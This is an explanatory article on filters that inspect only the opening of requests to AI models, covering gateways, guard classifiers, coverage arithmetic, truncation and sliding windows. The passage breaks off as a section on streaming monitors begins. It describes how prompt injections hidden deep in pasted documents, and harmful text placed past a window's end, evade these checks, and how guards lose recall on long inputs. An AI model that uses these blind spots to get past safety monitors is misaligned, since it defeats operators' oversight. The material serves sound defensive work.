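# Inspecting only the opening of requests to AI models: what early-window filters catch, miss and save

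## How traffic to an AI model is inspected

Companies that offer AI language models over the internet usually run filters on the traffic to and from them. A filter reads what a user sends to the model, or what the model writes back, and labels it allowed or disallowed. Operators use filters to block requests about violent crime, keep card numbers and other personal data out of the traffic, and catch prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model ignore its operator's instructions.

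Many filters read only part of the text that passes through them. An early-window classifier reads a text from the beginning up to a fixed limit, then classifies the whole text based on that part, which is called the inspection window. A one-line question fits well within the window, so the limit makes no difference. With a pasted contract or a long conversation, the filter may read only a few percent of the text, while the model receives all of it.

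Web servers measure length in bytes, some output filters in characters, and language models in tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model processes. It is about four characters of English, so 512 tokens are about 2,000 characters, or a little under 400 words. An English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so the amount of text that fits within a byte limit depends on the language.

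### From the user to the model

When a customer asks a shop's chat assistant whether she can return a pair of shoes, the shop's application puts her question and some other text into a structured format called JSON and sends the result as the body of a web request.

The request may first meet a web application firewall, a program that screens traffic before it reaches a site. The firewall has to find the prompt within the body of the request. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) describes how one commercial firewall does this. The firewall looks where the large model providers' formats put the prompt, and if it doesn't recognise the format, it scans the whole body. Scanning the whole body can raise false alarms, because a customer-name field that never reaches the model may still set off the detector for personal data. The detectors attach their results to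 the request, and the site's owner writes rules that use those results to block or log it. According to the product's documentation, Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, the firewall scans only incoming requests, and only those in JSON.

Behind the firewall there is often a gateway, a server that routes requests from the user to the model and can have them checked. A gateway built for AI traffic can split the request body into messages and identify who wrote each one. The filter in Kong's *AI Prompt Guard Policy*, part of a commercial gateway, checks only the text of the messages, not other fields such as the model's name. Filters like this one compare the text with a list of patterns. For anything that depends on meaning, the gateway can pass the text to a guard classifier, a separate model that labels a prompt or a reply as allowed or disallowed. Guard classifiers are usually language models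 themselves, so their limits are measured in tokens.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order of checks on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. The service checks the prompt against all the policies the customer has switched on, in parallel to save time. If the prompt violates any of them, the service sends the user a preset message and discards the model's run. Otherwise, it also checks the reply, and can replace it or mask the sensitive parts. The customer pays for one check if the service blocks the prompt, but for two checks and the model's run if it blocks the reply.

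Some services run the check and the model at the same time. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, offers a mode that does this and holds the reply until the check has finished. If the model takes longer than the check, the user hardly notices the check. Checking first delays every harmless request a little, but it avoids the model call when the filter blocks a request.

The model itself processes everything it receives, up to its context window. OpenAI's *Conversation state* defines this as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting input, output and reasoning tokens. A 2024 version of GPT-4o has a context window of 128,000 tokens, 250 times the size of a 512-token inspection window. Whoever runs the model can also inspect its internal numerical states, which no firewall or gateway can reach. They can do this with an activation probe, a small classifier that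 takes those states as input instead of text.

### The reply on its way back

The answer about the shoes is probably streamed, so the customer sees the first words while the model is still generating the rest. In the sample output in OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a joke arrives roughly one word at a time. OpenAI warns that partial replies may be harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores it offers with a reply arrive only after the full output has been generated.

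An operator who checks a stream must decide whether to hold the text back during the scan. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* offers both choices. In the default mode, the filter collects one or more chunks, scans them and then releases them, which adds some delay. In the asynchronous mode, the user gets each chunk at once while the scan runs in the background, so the filter can block only the text that follows a detection. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar pair of modes for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. In the asynchronous mode there, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters (some 250 tokens) of the offending text.

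Gateways can count the reply in tokens. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* gives the example of a 50-token buffer, which the gateway fills before each call to Amazon's filter, so a 1,000-token reply takes 20 calls. A larger buffer reduces the number of calls but delays the filter's verdicts.

### How a chat request is laid out

The model keeps no memory of the conversation between requests. OpenAI calls each request "independent and stateless", so the application usually resends the whole conversation each time. The request contains a list of messages, each with a role. The system instructions, in which the shop tells the assistant how to behave, come first, followed by the earlier messages from the customer and the assistant in order, and then the newest message. When the customer asks her fifth question, the request also includes her first four questions and the four answers.

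Because of this order, a filter whose window starts at the beginning of the whole request rereads the shop's instructions and the oldest messages at every turn. As the conversation grows, the newest message is the first to fall outside the window, although it is the only part that no filter has read before.

Several products avoid this by checking the end of the message list. By default, the filter in Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-guard*, for an open-source gateway, checks only the last message, and only text in the user's role. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* describes much the same default. Both filters can be set to check the conversation history and other roles too. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains how developers can get even finer control by having the filter assess only specific parts of a message.

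"The opening of a request" can mean the opening of the whole list of messages or the opening of the newest message, and a filter with the same token limit will behave very differently in the two cases. The newest message can be long too, for instance when someone pastes in a report, and it doesn't always come from a person. When a model acts as an agent, it calls other programs to carry out a task, and the results of those calls also go into the list. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has an option in its *BedrockGuardrailConfig* to check only the latest user message. The code has to search backwards for that message because the results of calls may come after it.

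Instead of resending the whole conversation, an application can send OpenAI only the new message and the identifier of the previous response. OpenAI then supplies the rest from storage (and still bills for it as input). A gateway between the application and the model can then read only the new message, whatever its settings.

### Why a window ends where it does

Some classifiers accept only a limited amount of text. The model in Meta's *Prompt Guard*, for example, accepts 512 tokens. Longer text is usually truncated, meaning that the part beyond the limit is dropped, unless the operator handles it another way.

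In other cases the limit comes from a buffer, because a server has to hold a body in memory to check it before passing it on. *Body buffering*, a page in the manual for another gateway, agentgateway, recommends strict limits where payloads are large or come from untrusted senders. The default limit is 2 mebibytes, or 32 for requests to a language model. In English text, 32 mebibytes would be around eight million tokens, far more than a guard classifier limited to 512 tokens could use. Web firewalls tend to stop much earlier, and AWS's own stops after 8 to 64 kilobytes of the body.

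The remaining reason is a choice to save time or money. Strands Agents recommends its latest-message option for long conversations because it is faster and cheaper. Amazon charges extra to forward more than the default amount of a request body to its firewall, according to AWS's *RequestBodyAssociatedResourceTypeConfig*. An operator who inspects less for these reasons can inspect more by accepting the added delay or expense, whereas a classifier's input limit calls for a different classifier or a different way of feeding text to it.

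Windows also differ in what they cover. An input window covers the request, an output window covers the reply, and a session window covers several turns of a conversation or an agent's whole run. By default, Kong's integration with Amazon's filter checks only the input, so it would let through a harmless-looking question even if the answer were harmful. Apache APISIX can check all the messages in a request together, which gives it a session window if the application includes the conversation history in that request.

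### Two ways to measure coverage

One and the same window can look generous or tiny depending on what one counts. Let L be the length of a request in tokens and W the size of the inspection window. Request coverage is the share of requests that fit wholly inside the window, which is the probability that a request is no longer than W:

Request coverage = P(L ≤ W)

Token coverage is the share of all tokens sent that the filter reads:

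Token coverage = E[min(L, W)] / E[L]

Here E is the average over all requests, and min(L, W) is the number of tokens the filter reads from each one. The filter reads all L tokens of a request if L is at most W, and only the first W tokens otherwise.

Suppose a service receives 900 requests of 400 tokens and 100 requests of 20,000 tokens, and its filter has a window of 512 tokens. The 900 short requests fit, so request coverage is 90%. The short requests total 360,000 tokens and the long ones 2,000,000. The filter reads all of the short requests and 512 tokens from each long one, or 51,200, so it reads 411,200 of the 2,360,000 tokens, about 17%.

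The 90% figure is useful to an operator who wants to know how many customers get a full check, and the 17% figure to one who worries about what long documents might contain. Doubling the window to 1,024 tokens would not change request coverage and would raise token coverage only to about 20%. This service would need a window of 8,200 tokens to read half of all tokens. The numbers are invented, and real traffic has a smoother spread of lengths, but a small share of very long requests will likewise put token coverage well below request coverage.

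### How to score a filter

Coverage describes what a filter reads, while two basic rates measure how good its verdicts are. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A narrow window limits recall, because even a perfect classifier can't recognise a harmful passage if neither the passage nor any sign of it falls inside the window.

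Researchers often report a single score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100). It combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the share of test prompts that are harmful. For example, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, would catch 900 and wrongly flag 10, for an F1 of 0.94. On 100,000 real requests, of which 100 are harmful, the same filter would catch 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct and F1 would drop to 0.15. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, and a high score on a balanced test is weak evidence about the number of false alarms in service.

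The operator must also decide whether to let through traffic the filter couldn't check (failing open) or block it (failing closed). By default, agentgateway fails closed when a body exceeds its buffer. Apache APISIX also rejects a body that is too large, but by default it lets a request through unchecked if it can't recognise the format. The operator faces the same choice when the checker is unavailable. In 2021 code for the Envoy proxy on pkg.go.dev, a lost connection to an outside checker produces an error by default, but a setting lets traffic continue.

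### Four positions on how much to read

There are four views on how much of the traffic a filter should read. Some people think the opening is enough, because most requests are short and the start of a long one usually shows what it is about. Supporters of segmentation would split every long text into pieces, classify each piece and combine the verdicts, so that no part goes unread. Others prefer a streaming monitor, a classifier that repeatedly checks a reply while the model is writing it and can cut the reply off as soon as it turns harmful. A fourth group favours a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more.

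## The case for reading only the opening

An early-window classifier catches a harmful request if some sign of the harm falls inside its window and the classifier recognises that sign. Its recall is therefore a product:

Recall = s × r

Here s is the share of harmful requests that show a sign of harm inside the window, and r is the share of those that the classifier catches. Reading further into each request raises s, and a better classifier raises r. People who favour reading only the opening think that s is already close to 1 on an ordinary service, so the operator's money is better spent on raising r.

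Supporters of early-window filters argue that most requests are short enough to fit inside the window whole. Long requests tend to state their purpose early. Someone who pastes in a contract, for example, will often write "summarise this" above it. A check that has to finish before the model starts also delays every harmless request, and reading only the opening can shorten that delay. Finally, most people who want something forbidden ask for it directly, without knowing that the filter has a window or where it ends.

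Suppose 90% of harmful requests fit inside the window, and half of the rest are recognizably harmful from the opening. Then s is 0.95, and a classifier that catches 90% of the recognizable requests has a recall of 85.5%. Reading every request to the end would raise recall to 90%, assuming the classifier did equally well on long texts. A classifier that caught 95% of the recognizable requests would get slightly past 90% from the opening alone. With the first classifier, the filter misses 5% of harmful requests because of the unread text and another 9.5% because of the classifier's mistakes.

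The numbers are invented, though, and the result depends heavily on the first one, which is about the length of harmful requests, not requests in general. If 40% of harmful requests were too long for the window, and half of those could still be recognized from their openings, s would fall to 0.8 and recall to 72%. Reading whole requests would then raise recall by 18 points. The claim about ordinary users is also plausible but hard to check, because an operator whose filter reads only openings has no record of what it missed.

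### What network engineers learned from openings

Network engineers faced a similar choice twenty years ago. Data travels between two computers as a series of packets, and the whole exchange is called a connection. An operator who wants to block or slow certain kinds of traffic has to identify the application that opened a connection before it ends. Operators traditionally relied on the port number, a label that by convention identifies the service. By the mid-2000s port numbers had become unreliable, and the best alternatives could identify the application only after the connection had ended.

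Bernaille and colleagues, in *Traffic classification on the fly* (2006), proposed identifying the application behind a connection from its first five packets. *Early application identification* (2006) tested the idea on traffic from eight networks. The size and direction of the first few packets were enough to tell applications apart, so the method could group connections without analysing the packets' contents.

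This probably works because programs follow protocols. A mail program and a mail server have to exchange greetings in a prescribed order, and a web browser begins differently. People writing to a language model follow no protocol, though the application they use comes closer to following one because it typically opens every request with the same instructions. A method that recognises openings well could therefore identify which shop an assistant belongs to without identifying what the customer wants.

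Security staff at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California wanted recordings of network traffic so that they could investigate break-ins, but the network carried 1.5 terabytes a day, too much to store in full. They kept about 4% of it by leaving out whole kinds of traffic, including the web. *Building a Time Machine* (Kornexl, Paxson and colleagues, 2005) described a recorder that instead kept the first 20 kilobytes of every connection and discarded the rest.

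The design relies on a heavy tail, meaning that a few very long connections carry most of the volume. Kornexl and colleagues looked at a week of connections on each of three networks: the laboratory's own, a nearby computing centre's and one shared by the Munich universities. Only 12 to 15% of connections were longer than 20 kilobytes, but they carried 87% to 99.86% of all bytes.

At the laboratory, the recorder discarded 98% of the traffic on average, and 90 gigabytes of disk held three to five days of TCP connections, the type that carries web pages and most mail. In early tests in Munich, where web traffic took up a larger share, it discarded about 85%. The recorder also helped laboratory staff confirm that an attacker had broken in, because the server's response to a web request was still on disk when they investigated it three days later.

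The laboratory's recorder kept nearly 90% of connections whole while storing about 2% of the traffic, which is among the clearest evidence for reading only the opening. In the simulations, halving the limit from 20 to 10 kilobytes reduced the storage needed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, because the higher limit had already removed most of the data in long connections.

Three years later, a follow-up by Maier, Sommer and colleagues, *Enriching Network Security Analysis with Time Travel* (2008), found that 91 to 94% of connections at three sites were shorter than 10 kilobytes. However, more than half of all connections carried no content, and the 10-kilobyte limit cut off 14 to 19% of the rest. An AI service could similarly overestimate its request coverage by counting empty or automated test requests.

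Maier and colleagues also called it a fundamental limitation that the recorder would miss an attack that came after the limit. They could reduce the risk by setting different limits for different kinds of traffic, and they planned to make the limit less predictable. They also connected the recorder to an intrusion detection system, which watches live traffic for attacks and could lift the limit for a suspicious computer. Within three years, the recorder's designers had stopped treating the opening as enough in every case.

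A more basic reason for caution about applying this to AI traffic is that the recorder never had to block anything. It kept material for a human analyst, who might be content with the start of a connection because it contains the logins and file names. According to the project's own page, Zeek's *time machine*, most of the interesting data is in the first few packets, but analysis suffers if the limit is too low. None of this measures recall for a filter that must decide immediately whether a request is harmful.

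### How long prompts have become

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 300 AI models, has published figures on the length of prompts. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, without access to the text itself. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, while the average reply grew from about 150 tokens to 400. (Elsewhere they put prompt and reply together at a little over 5,400 tokens in late 2025, so these averages are rough.)

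An average is enough to put a ceiling on token coverage. A filter never reads more than W tokens of any request, so

Token coverage ≤ W / E[L]

A filter that reads only the first 512 tokens of each request could cover at most about 34% of all prompt tokens when prompts averaged 1,500 tokens. Now that they average 6,000, it can cover less than 9%. An operator would have to quadruple the window to keep the old 34% maximum, and actual coverage is lower if some requests are shorter than the window.

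The average prompt length doesn't determine how many requests fit in the window. If every prompt were exactly 6,000 tokens long, a 512-token window would hold none of them in full. If 900 prompts out of 1,000 had 400 tokens and the other 100 had 56,400, the average would also be 6,000, but the window would hold 90% of the prompts in full. So the growth in the average neither supports nor refutes the claim that most requests are short. An operator can check that claim only with the distribution of lengths in its own logs.

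No more than a tenth of requests can be longer than ten times the average, because otherwise those requests alone would push the average above its actual value. With an average of 6,000 tokens, a window of 60,000 would therefore hold at least 90% of requests, however much their lengths vary, but the average doesn't guarantee that any request would fit in a window of 512.

Most of the growth in average prompt length comes from programming. Aubakirova and colleagues found that requests about code routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed comparatively short. Programming also grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year. The operator of a shop's AI assistant might conclude that the longer averages don't apply to the requests it receives.

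That is partly right. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If they are 3.5 times as long and account for half of the tokens, they make up about two requests in nine. With an overall average of 6,000 tokens, the remaining requests would average around 3,900 tokens. This is a rough estimate, but it is still more than seven times a 512-token window.

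When a request that was already too long for the window gets longer, token coverage falls but request coverage doesn't change. Request coverage falls only when requests that used to fit no longer do, for instance when a customer switches from typing questions to using a coding agent that sends whole files. An operator who watches only request coverage could therefore miss a large increase in unread text.

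Some of that text is earlier conversation that applications resend, which counts toward prompt tokens. A filter that starts at the newest message would have less text to read than these averages suggest, and much of what it skipped would be text it had checked on an earlier turn.

OpenRouter itself uses an early-window classifier to find out what people use the models for. It runs a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, and the classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens. That is just over 1% of a 20,000-token programming request. Aubakirova and colleagues base all their findings about categories on these labels, so they evidently think the opening reveals the topic well enough.

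However, a prompt's topic is easier to identify than its purpose. If a prompt opens with instructions for a coding assistant, a classifier can label it "programming" before the user's message begins. Detecting harm requires checking what the user wants the assistant to program.

### How a gateway sends part of a request to a checker

Several companies have built gateways on Envoy, an open-source proxy. Envoy's *External Authorization* describes a filter that calls a separate service to decide whether a request may proceed, and an operator can put a guard classifier behind that service. This setup is an example of how an early window arises in practice.

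Envoy holds each incoming request while it consults the checking service. It includes the request body only if the operator turns that option on and sets a limit in bytes. Envoy then collects the body in memory and, if the whole body arrives before the limit is reached, sends all of it to the service.

If the body reaches the limit first and the operator hasn't allowed partial messages, Envoy rejects the request with error 413 (content too large) without consulting the checker. According to the definitions on pkg.go.dev, it does this even if the operator has chosen to let traffic through when the checker fails. If the operator has allowed partial messages, Envoy sends the checker what it has collected so far, and the user sees no error.

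Envoy adds a header to the check, x-envoy-auth-partial-body, which is true if the body is incomplete and false otherwise. The checker then has 200 milliseconds by default to answer. If the answer is no, the user gets error 403 (forbidden). If it is yes, Envoy sends the full request to the model, including any part the checker never received.

The marker helps only if the checker uses it. A checker that ignores it will classify a fragment as if it were the whole request. The marker is also only true or false, so it doesn't show how much is missing. When Envoy calls the checker over plain HTTP, the length it states is that of the fragment, not of the whole request.

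Envoy's sample configuration sets the limit at 1,024 bytes and allows partial messages. The sample illustrates the settings and isn't a recommendation. In English, 1,024 bytes is about 256 tokens, or some 200 words. If prompts averaged 6,000 tokens, a filter with this limit could inspect at most about 4% of the tokens.

The 1,024 bytes also start at the beginning of the body, which may contain the model's name, some JSON punctuation and the operator's instructions. If the shop from the earlier example has written 200 words of instructions for its assistant, the customer's question will fall outside the window on every turn, including the first, and the checker would keep approving the shop's own text. It couldn't easily skip to the newest message, because the fragment doesn't include that message and an ordinary parser can't read truncated JSON.

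An operator can raise the limit. *ext auth server* documents an Envoy-based product from Solo.io in which the default is 4 kilobytes, or about 1,000 tokens. But larger buffers make the server more likely to run out of memory, according to Envoy. A bug report filed with Red Hat describes a setup with partial messages allowed, in which error 413 became more frequent as the tester raised the limit. Every request failed once the limit was above 1,048,577 bytes, about a megabyte.

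A gateway can instead wait for the complete request body before forwarding any of it. The buffer in Envoy Gateway's *Request Buffering* does this by default, and rejects a body that exceeds the limit. Waiting needn't delay the answer much, since the model can't properly respond until it has the whole prompt. The timing argument for reading only the opening is therefore mainly about how long the classifier takes to process the text, which varies between classifiers.

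### When the opening is enough

The shop assistant is a good candidate for an early-window filter, as long as the filter starts at the customer's newest message. Customers type a few sentences, so a window of 512 tokens would hold nearly every message. The filter can skip the instructions, which come from the shop, and the earlier questions, which it has already checked. If it misses a harmful request, a filter on the reply may still catch the result, and an assistant that can only look up orders and explain return policies can't do much harm.

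Most of this no longer applies when the same filter runs on a service that reviews documents or writes code. Requests there are long, and much of the text comes from files or web pages that the user may not have read. An innocent user can paste in a report with a prompt injection on page 30. The opening of the request would describe the user's purpose accurately and give no sign of the injection.

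The case also fails if harmful requests are longer than harmless ones. Even with request coverage of 99%, the 1% of requests that don't fit in the window could contain most of the harm. And it fails if people learn where the window ends and place harmful text beyond it, because figures about ordinary traffic are then of very little use for estimating recall.

An operator can test the premise that a request's purpose is clear from its opening by running a classifier on the full text of randomly chosen long requests and comparing the results with those based on the opening alone. Harmful requests are usually rare, though. If one long request in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, which is too few to tell whether the opening reveals half of them or four fifths.

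## The case for reading everything in pieces

Supporters of segmentation think a filter should check every part of a request before that part reaches the model. The filter classifies every piece, so token coverage is 100% however long the request is. Even a sign of harm on page 30 falls inside some piece, so recall depends mainly on whether the classifier recognises it within that piece.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small models that label a text as benign or malicious. They look for prompt injections and for jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety features. For prompts over the models' 512-token limit, Meta recommends splitting the text and scanning the segments in parallel, so that the filter can find an attack anywhere in it. Groq, which hosts the larger model, reports in its own *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation that this model, trained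 on attacks in several languages, catches 97.5% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless texts. Groq also recommends splitting long inputs but gives no separate figures for split texts.

Many similar detectors come without such advice. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared 14 prompt-injection detectors, running each one as its documentation describes. Ten accept at most 512 tokens, and none accepts more than 2,048. Only four, including three from Meta, had documentation that called for splitting long inputs. The other ten processed long inputs in truncated form.

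### What truncation leaves out

An operator can truncate a request by dropping its beginning, middle or end. Whichever part the operator drops, a classifier with a 512-token limit reads under 3% of a 20,000-token request.

A filter that drops the end of a text is an early-window filter. It can miss the newest message in a long conversation or a question that follows a pasted document. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined a filter with a component that cuts texts off at 256 tokens. In one of his tests, each input contained a passage, then a question about it, then an answer that the filter had to check against the passage. The cut removed both the question and the answer from over 60% of the inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and from all the longer ones, so the component had no answer to check.

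Dropping the beginning of a request keeps the newest text but loses the context that explains it. If a customer writes "now do the same for the other one", a filter can't identify what she is asking for without the earlier turns. Dropping the beginning also removes the top of a long document when the user has typed a short question underneath.

A filter can also drop the middle of a long prompt and keep both ends. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rapid Response*, a study of how quickly a filter can adapt to new jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Their filter was Llama Guard 2, an older guard model from Meta with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Its prompt template places instructions before and after the text being judged, and the model may not work properly if either set is missing, so they cut the middle out of any prompt that was too long. This leaves almost 60% of a 20,000-token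 prompt unread. The user's own words are often at the top or the bottom, so this may be the best of the three cuts for judging what the user wants, but it is a poor choice for catching a prompt injection on page 30 of a pasted report.

### How a sliding window works

The simplest way to split a text is to lay the pieces end to end. A boundary can then fall in the middle of a harmful passage, leaving half of it in one piece and half in the next. A sliding window avoids most such cases by letting the pieces overlap. Let L be the length of the text, w the size of the window and s the stride, which is the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next. (This s has nothing to do with the share s in the formula for recall.) If the text is longer than the window, the classifier has to run this many times:

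Passes = ⌈(L − w) / s⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. The first window covers w tokens and each further window adds s new ones, so the remaining L − w tokens take (L − w) / s more windows.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard classifier that Astroware AI released in July 2026, gives an example with a text of 10,000 tokens, a window of 4,096 and a stride of 2,048. The first window leaves 5,904 tokens, and each later pass covers up to 2,048 new ones, so the classifier needs four passes in total, compared with three if the windows didn't overlap.

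Smaller windows need many more passes. A prompt of 6,000 tokens, the recent average at OpenRouter, takes 12 passes if the 512-token pieces are laid end to end and 23 if each piece overlaps the next by half. The passes can run in parallel, so with enough hardware, more passes need not add delay.

Consecutive windows overlap by w − s tokens, so any passage of that length or shorter lies whole inside at least one window. With HaloGuard's numbers, the limit is 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. With a 512-token window and a stride of 256, it is only about 190 words. A longer passage may be split, but some window will still contain a good part of it.

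Some evidence on how much overlap is useful comes from a different task, detecting AI-written Chinese text. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tested detectors with 512-token windows and overlaps from 0 to 95%. Accuracy peaked at an overlap of half the window for one group of three detectors and a fifth for another three, and neighbouring settings differed little. However, these detectors average their scores over all windows, so one badly placed boundary hardly matters to them, but it matters more to a filter searching for a single short passage.

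HaloGuard flags the whole text if it finds any window unsafe, rather than averaging the windows' scores. Suppose a text has 20 windows, and the classifier gives one of them a 95% chance of being harmful and the others 1% each. The average is under 6%, so a filter that relied on it would let the text through. Averaging makes sense for detecting AI-written text, because there the question is about the text as a whole, but a request for something forbidden is just as harmful with 19 windows of harmless text around it. However, when one window is enough to flag a text, every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

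### HaloGuard's two passes

HaloGuard's developers propose an inline check that reads a single window before the model starts. The sliding window runs separately as a monitor, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. They recommend the monitor for detecting abuse, finding policy violations and studying jailbreaks.

A long request can therefore reach the model with most of its text unread. The second pass may reveal misuse, and the operator can then close the account, but the model may already have answered. The strict version of this view would require the operator to hold the request until every window had passed inspection.

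HaloGuard comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On seven public sets of test prompts, the smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guard. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger model had an F1 of about 92, but its error rates differ between two tables in the report, with 7.7% missed and 4.7% wrongly flagged in one, and 9.6% and 3.5% in the other. The developers also reviewed 1,420 apparent errors and concluded that about half were mistakes in the tests' labels. With those labels corrected, the smaller model's miss rate falls to 3.1%. However, the developers used their own safety policy to judge the labels, and someone with a different policy might have corrected fewer.

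These are good results for short prompts, but the report doesn't test the sliding window. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) lists average prompt lengths of 11 to 131 words for the same seven test sets, so the typical prompt would fit easily into one window of any size discussed here. HaloGuard's developers also limited training inputs to 1,200 tokens. A window of 4,096 tokens is more than three times that limit, and the model's accuracy at that length is unknown.

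### Splitting text at the gateway

The networking company F5 includes a filter based on technology from Meta in its AI gateway. The filter splits a prompt into chunks of 512 tokens by default, each overlapping the next by half, and classifies them in batches. F5 gives the usual reason for the overlap, which is that an injection at the edge of one chunk will still show up in the next.

An operator can make the chunks as small as 32 tokens or turn the overlap off. F5 warns that smaller chunks can be faster but may miss important context, and that a large overlap makes the classifier reprocess the same tokens for little benefit. By default, the filter skips the operator's instructions and the assistant's earlier replies. F5 labels the filter experimental and tells customers not to use it in production, so it shows only that a gateway can check requests in chunks, not that this is common practice.

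Segmentation also requires the checker to receive the whole text. If Envoy sends it only the first 1,024 bytes of a request, the checker can't split or inspect the rest.

### When the meaning lies between the pieces

The main objection to segmentation is that a piece can look harmless when its meaning depends on another piece. Suppose a hospital wants to keep named patients' diagnoses from reaching an outside model. A pasted report identifies "Patient A" as Maria Novak on page 2 and gives Patient A's diagnosis on page 30. A filter that reads the pages separately finds a name in one piece and an anonymous diagnosis in another, and passes both. Overlapping the pieces doesn't help, because the two pages are much more than one window apart.

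*Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that splitting text for safety checks relies on the assumption that harmful intent will show clearly enough in at least one piece. This is reasonable for a prompt injection, which usually has to state an instruction somewhere, but less so for a request whose purpose emerges gradually.

Missing context can also make a harmless text look harmful. A threatening letter in chapter 12 of a crime novel may fill a whole window, and a classifier given only that window can't identify it as fiction. Supporters of reading only the opening could fairly point out that the manuscript's first page would have shown it was a novel.

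A common suggestion is to use a guard model with a longer window, so that the hospital's guard can read all 30 pages in one pass and process the name and the diagnosis together. Several existing guards can take in tens of thousands of words, but they may still fail to detect what is in a long text.

### How accurate guards are on long texts

Chen and colleagues tested this with 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. They took short texts already labeled safe or unsafe from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded each with neutral Wikipedia passages until the total reached a set length, between 256 and 32,768 words. The added text was harmless, so the correct label stayed the same.

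The guards caught about 73% of the unsafe texts at 256 words, 61% at 1,024 words, 44% at 4,096 and 23% at 32,768. Their accuracy on safe texts hardly changed on average. Most guards therefore tended to label everything safe as the inputs grew longer. The size of the drop varied widely between guards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell only from 84% to 69%, while Llama Guard 4 fell from 56% to 7%. Recall also fell with length, by 33 to 41 percentage points across six guards, when Chen and colleagues used conversations, computer code or Chinese text as filler.

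An operator can look for the same weakness without labelled data. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) defines a "flip rate", the share of cases in which adding retrieved documents to the text changes a guard's verdict. Harmless documents should rarely change a reliable guard's verdict.

Recall might have dropped because guards handle long inputs badly in general, or because the harmless text diluted the harmful part. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues ran a second test in which they repeated the unsafe text until it filled the whole input. Recall then fell by only 18 points between the shortest and the longest inputs, compared with about 50 in the main test, so most of the original drop came from dilution.

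The researchers also measured attention in six of the guards. Attention is the weight a language model gives each part of its input when it forms a verdict, and the weights add up to a fixed total. As the filler grew, the weight on the unsafe passage shrank to between a third and a fifth of its original size. In texts of about 8,000 words or more, recall rose from 48% to 70% when the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage.

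Nobody knows in advance which part of a text is harmful, so hiding the filler isn't possible in practice. Cutting the text into pieces has a similar effect, because the harmful passage makes up a large share of whichever piece contains it. Chen and colleagues split the texts into non-overlapping pieces and flagged a text if the guard classified any piece as unsafe. The table gives the average F1 of six guards, out of 100.

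| Length of text in words | Whole text in one pass | Pieces of 128 words |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.9 |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.8 |
| 16,384 | 49.2 | 78.4 |
| 32,768 | 40.2 | 77.4 |

Splitting made the guards slightly worse at 256 words but helped from 1,024 words on. At the greatest length it nearly doubled the score, though it required 256 passes per text. These figures seriously weaken the case for just buying a guard with a longer window. A longer window lets a guard connect page 2 with page 30, but most of these guards couldn't reliably find a self-contained harmful passage.

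The two methods can work together. Chen and colleagues also had the guard read the whole text first and then, if it found nothing, read it in pieces whose size depended on the length of the text. On two sets of attacks that use long prompts, the combination raised average recall from 74% to 100% and from 65% to 81%. On the main test set, it also raised the false positive rate from 17% to 29%. Some of the harmless texts came from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, but an operator could hardly block requests automatically with a rate anywhere near 29%.

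A detector built for the purpose can do better. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested one that searches emails for prompt injections, using windows of 15 words and a stride of 5. A 20-word email takes two windows and a 2,000-word email takes 398. Even with a threshold high enough to flag no harmless emails, the detector caught at least 95% of attacks at every length. Catching every attack meant wrongly flagging 0.2% of harmless emails at 20 words and almost 30% at 2,000, so the study recommends setting thresholds according to length.

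All of this evidence favours segmentation partly because of how the researchers built their tests. They inserted a short, self-contained harmful text into harmless surroundings, so one piece was likely to contain everything the classifier needed. These results don't measure how often a filter that reads in pieces would miss a case like the hospital's, where the harm comes from combining two passages.

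Real long prompts may also be less diluted than these artificial ones. Ronchetti compared the first, middle and last 256 tokens of prompts longer than 1,000 tokens in a public moderation dataset. A simple text classifier separated harmful prompts from harmless ones about equally well using any of the three. When the harmful topic runs through the whole text like this, a filter can judge the prompt nearly as well from the first piece as from any other.

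## The case for reading continuously and stopping early

A pasted report is complete before the model starts work on it, so a filter can split it into pieces and classify them all at once. A streaming monitor has to classify a reply while the model is still writing it, because the user may have read most of it by the time it is finished.

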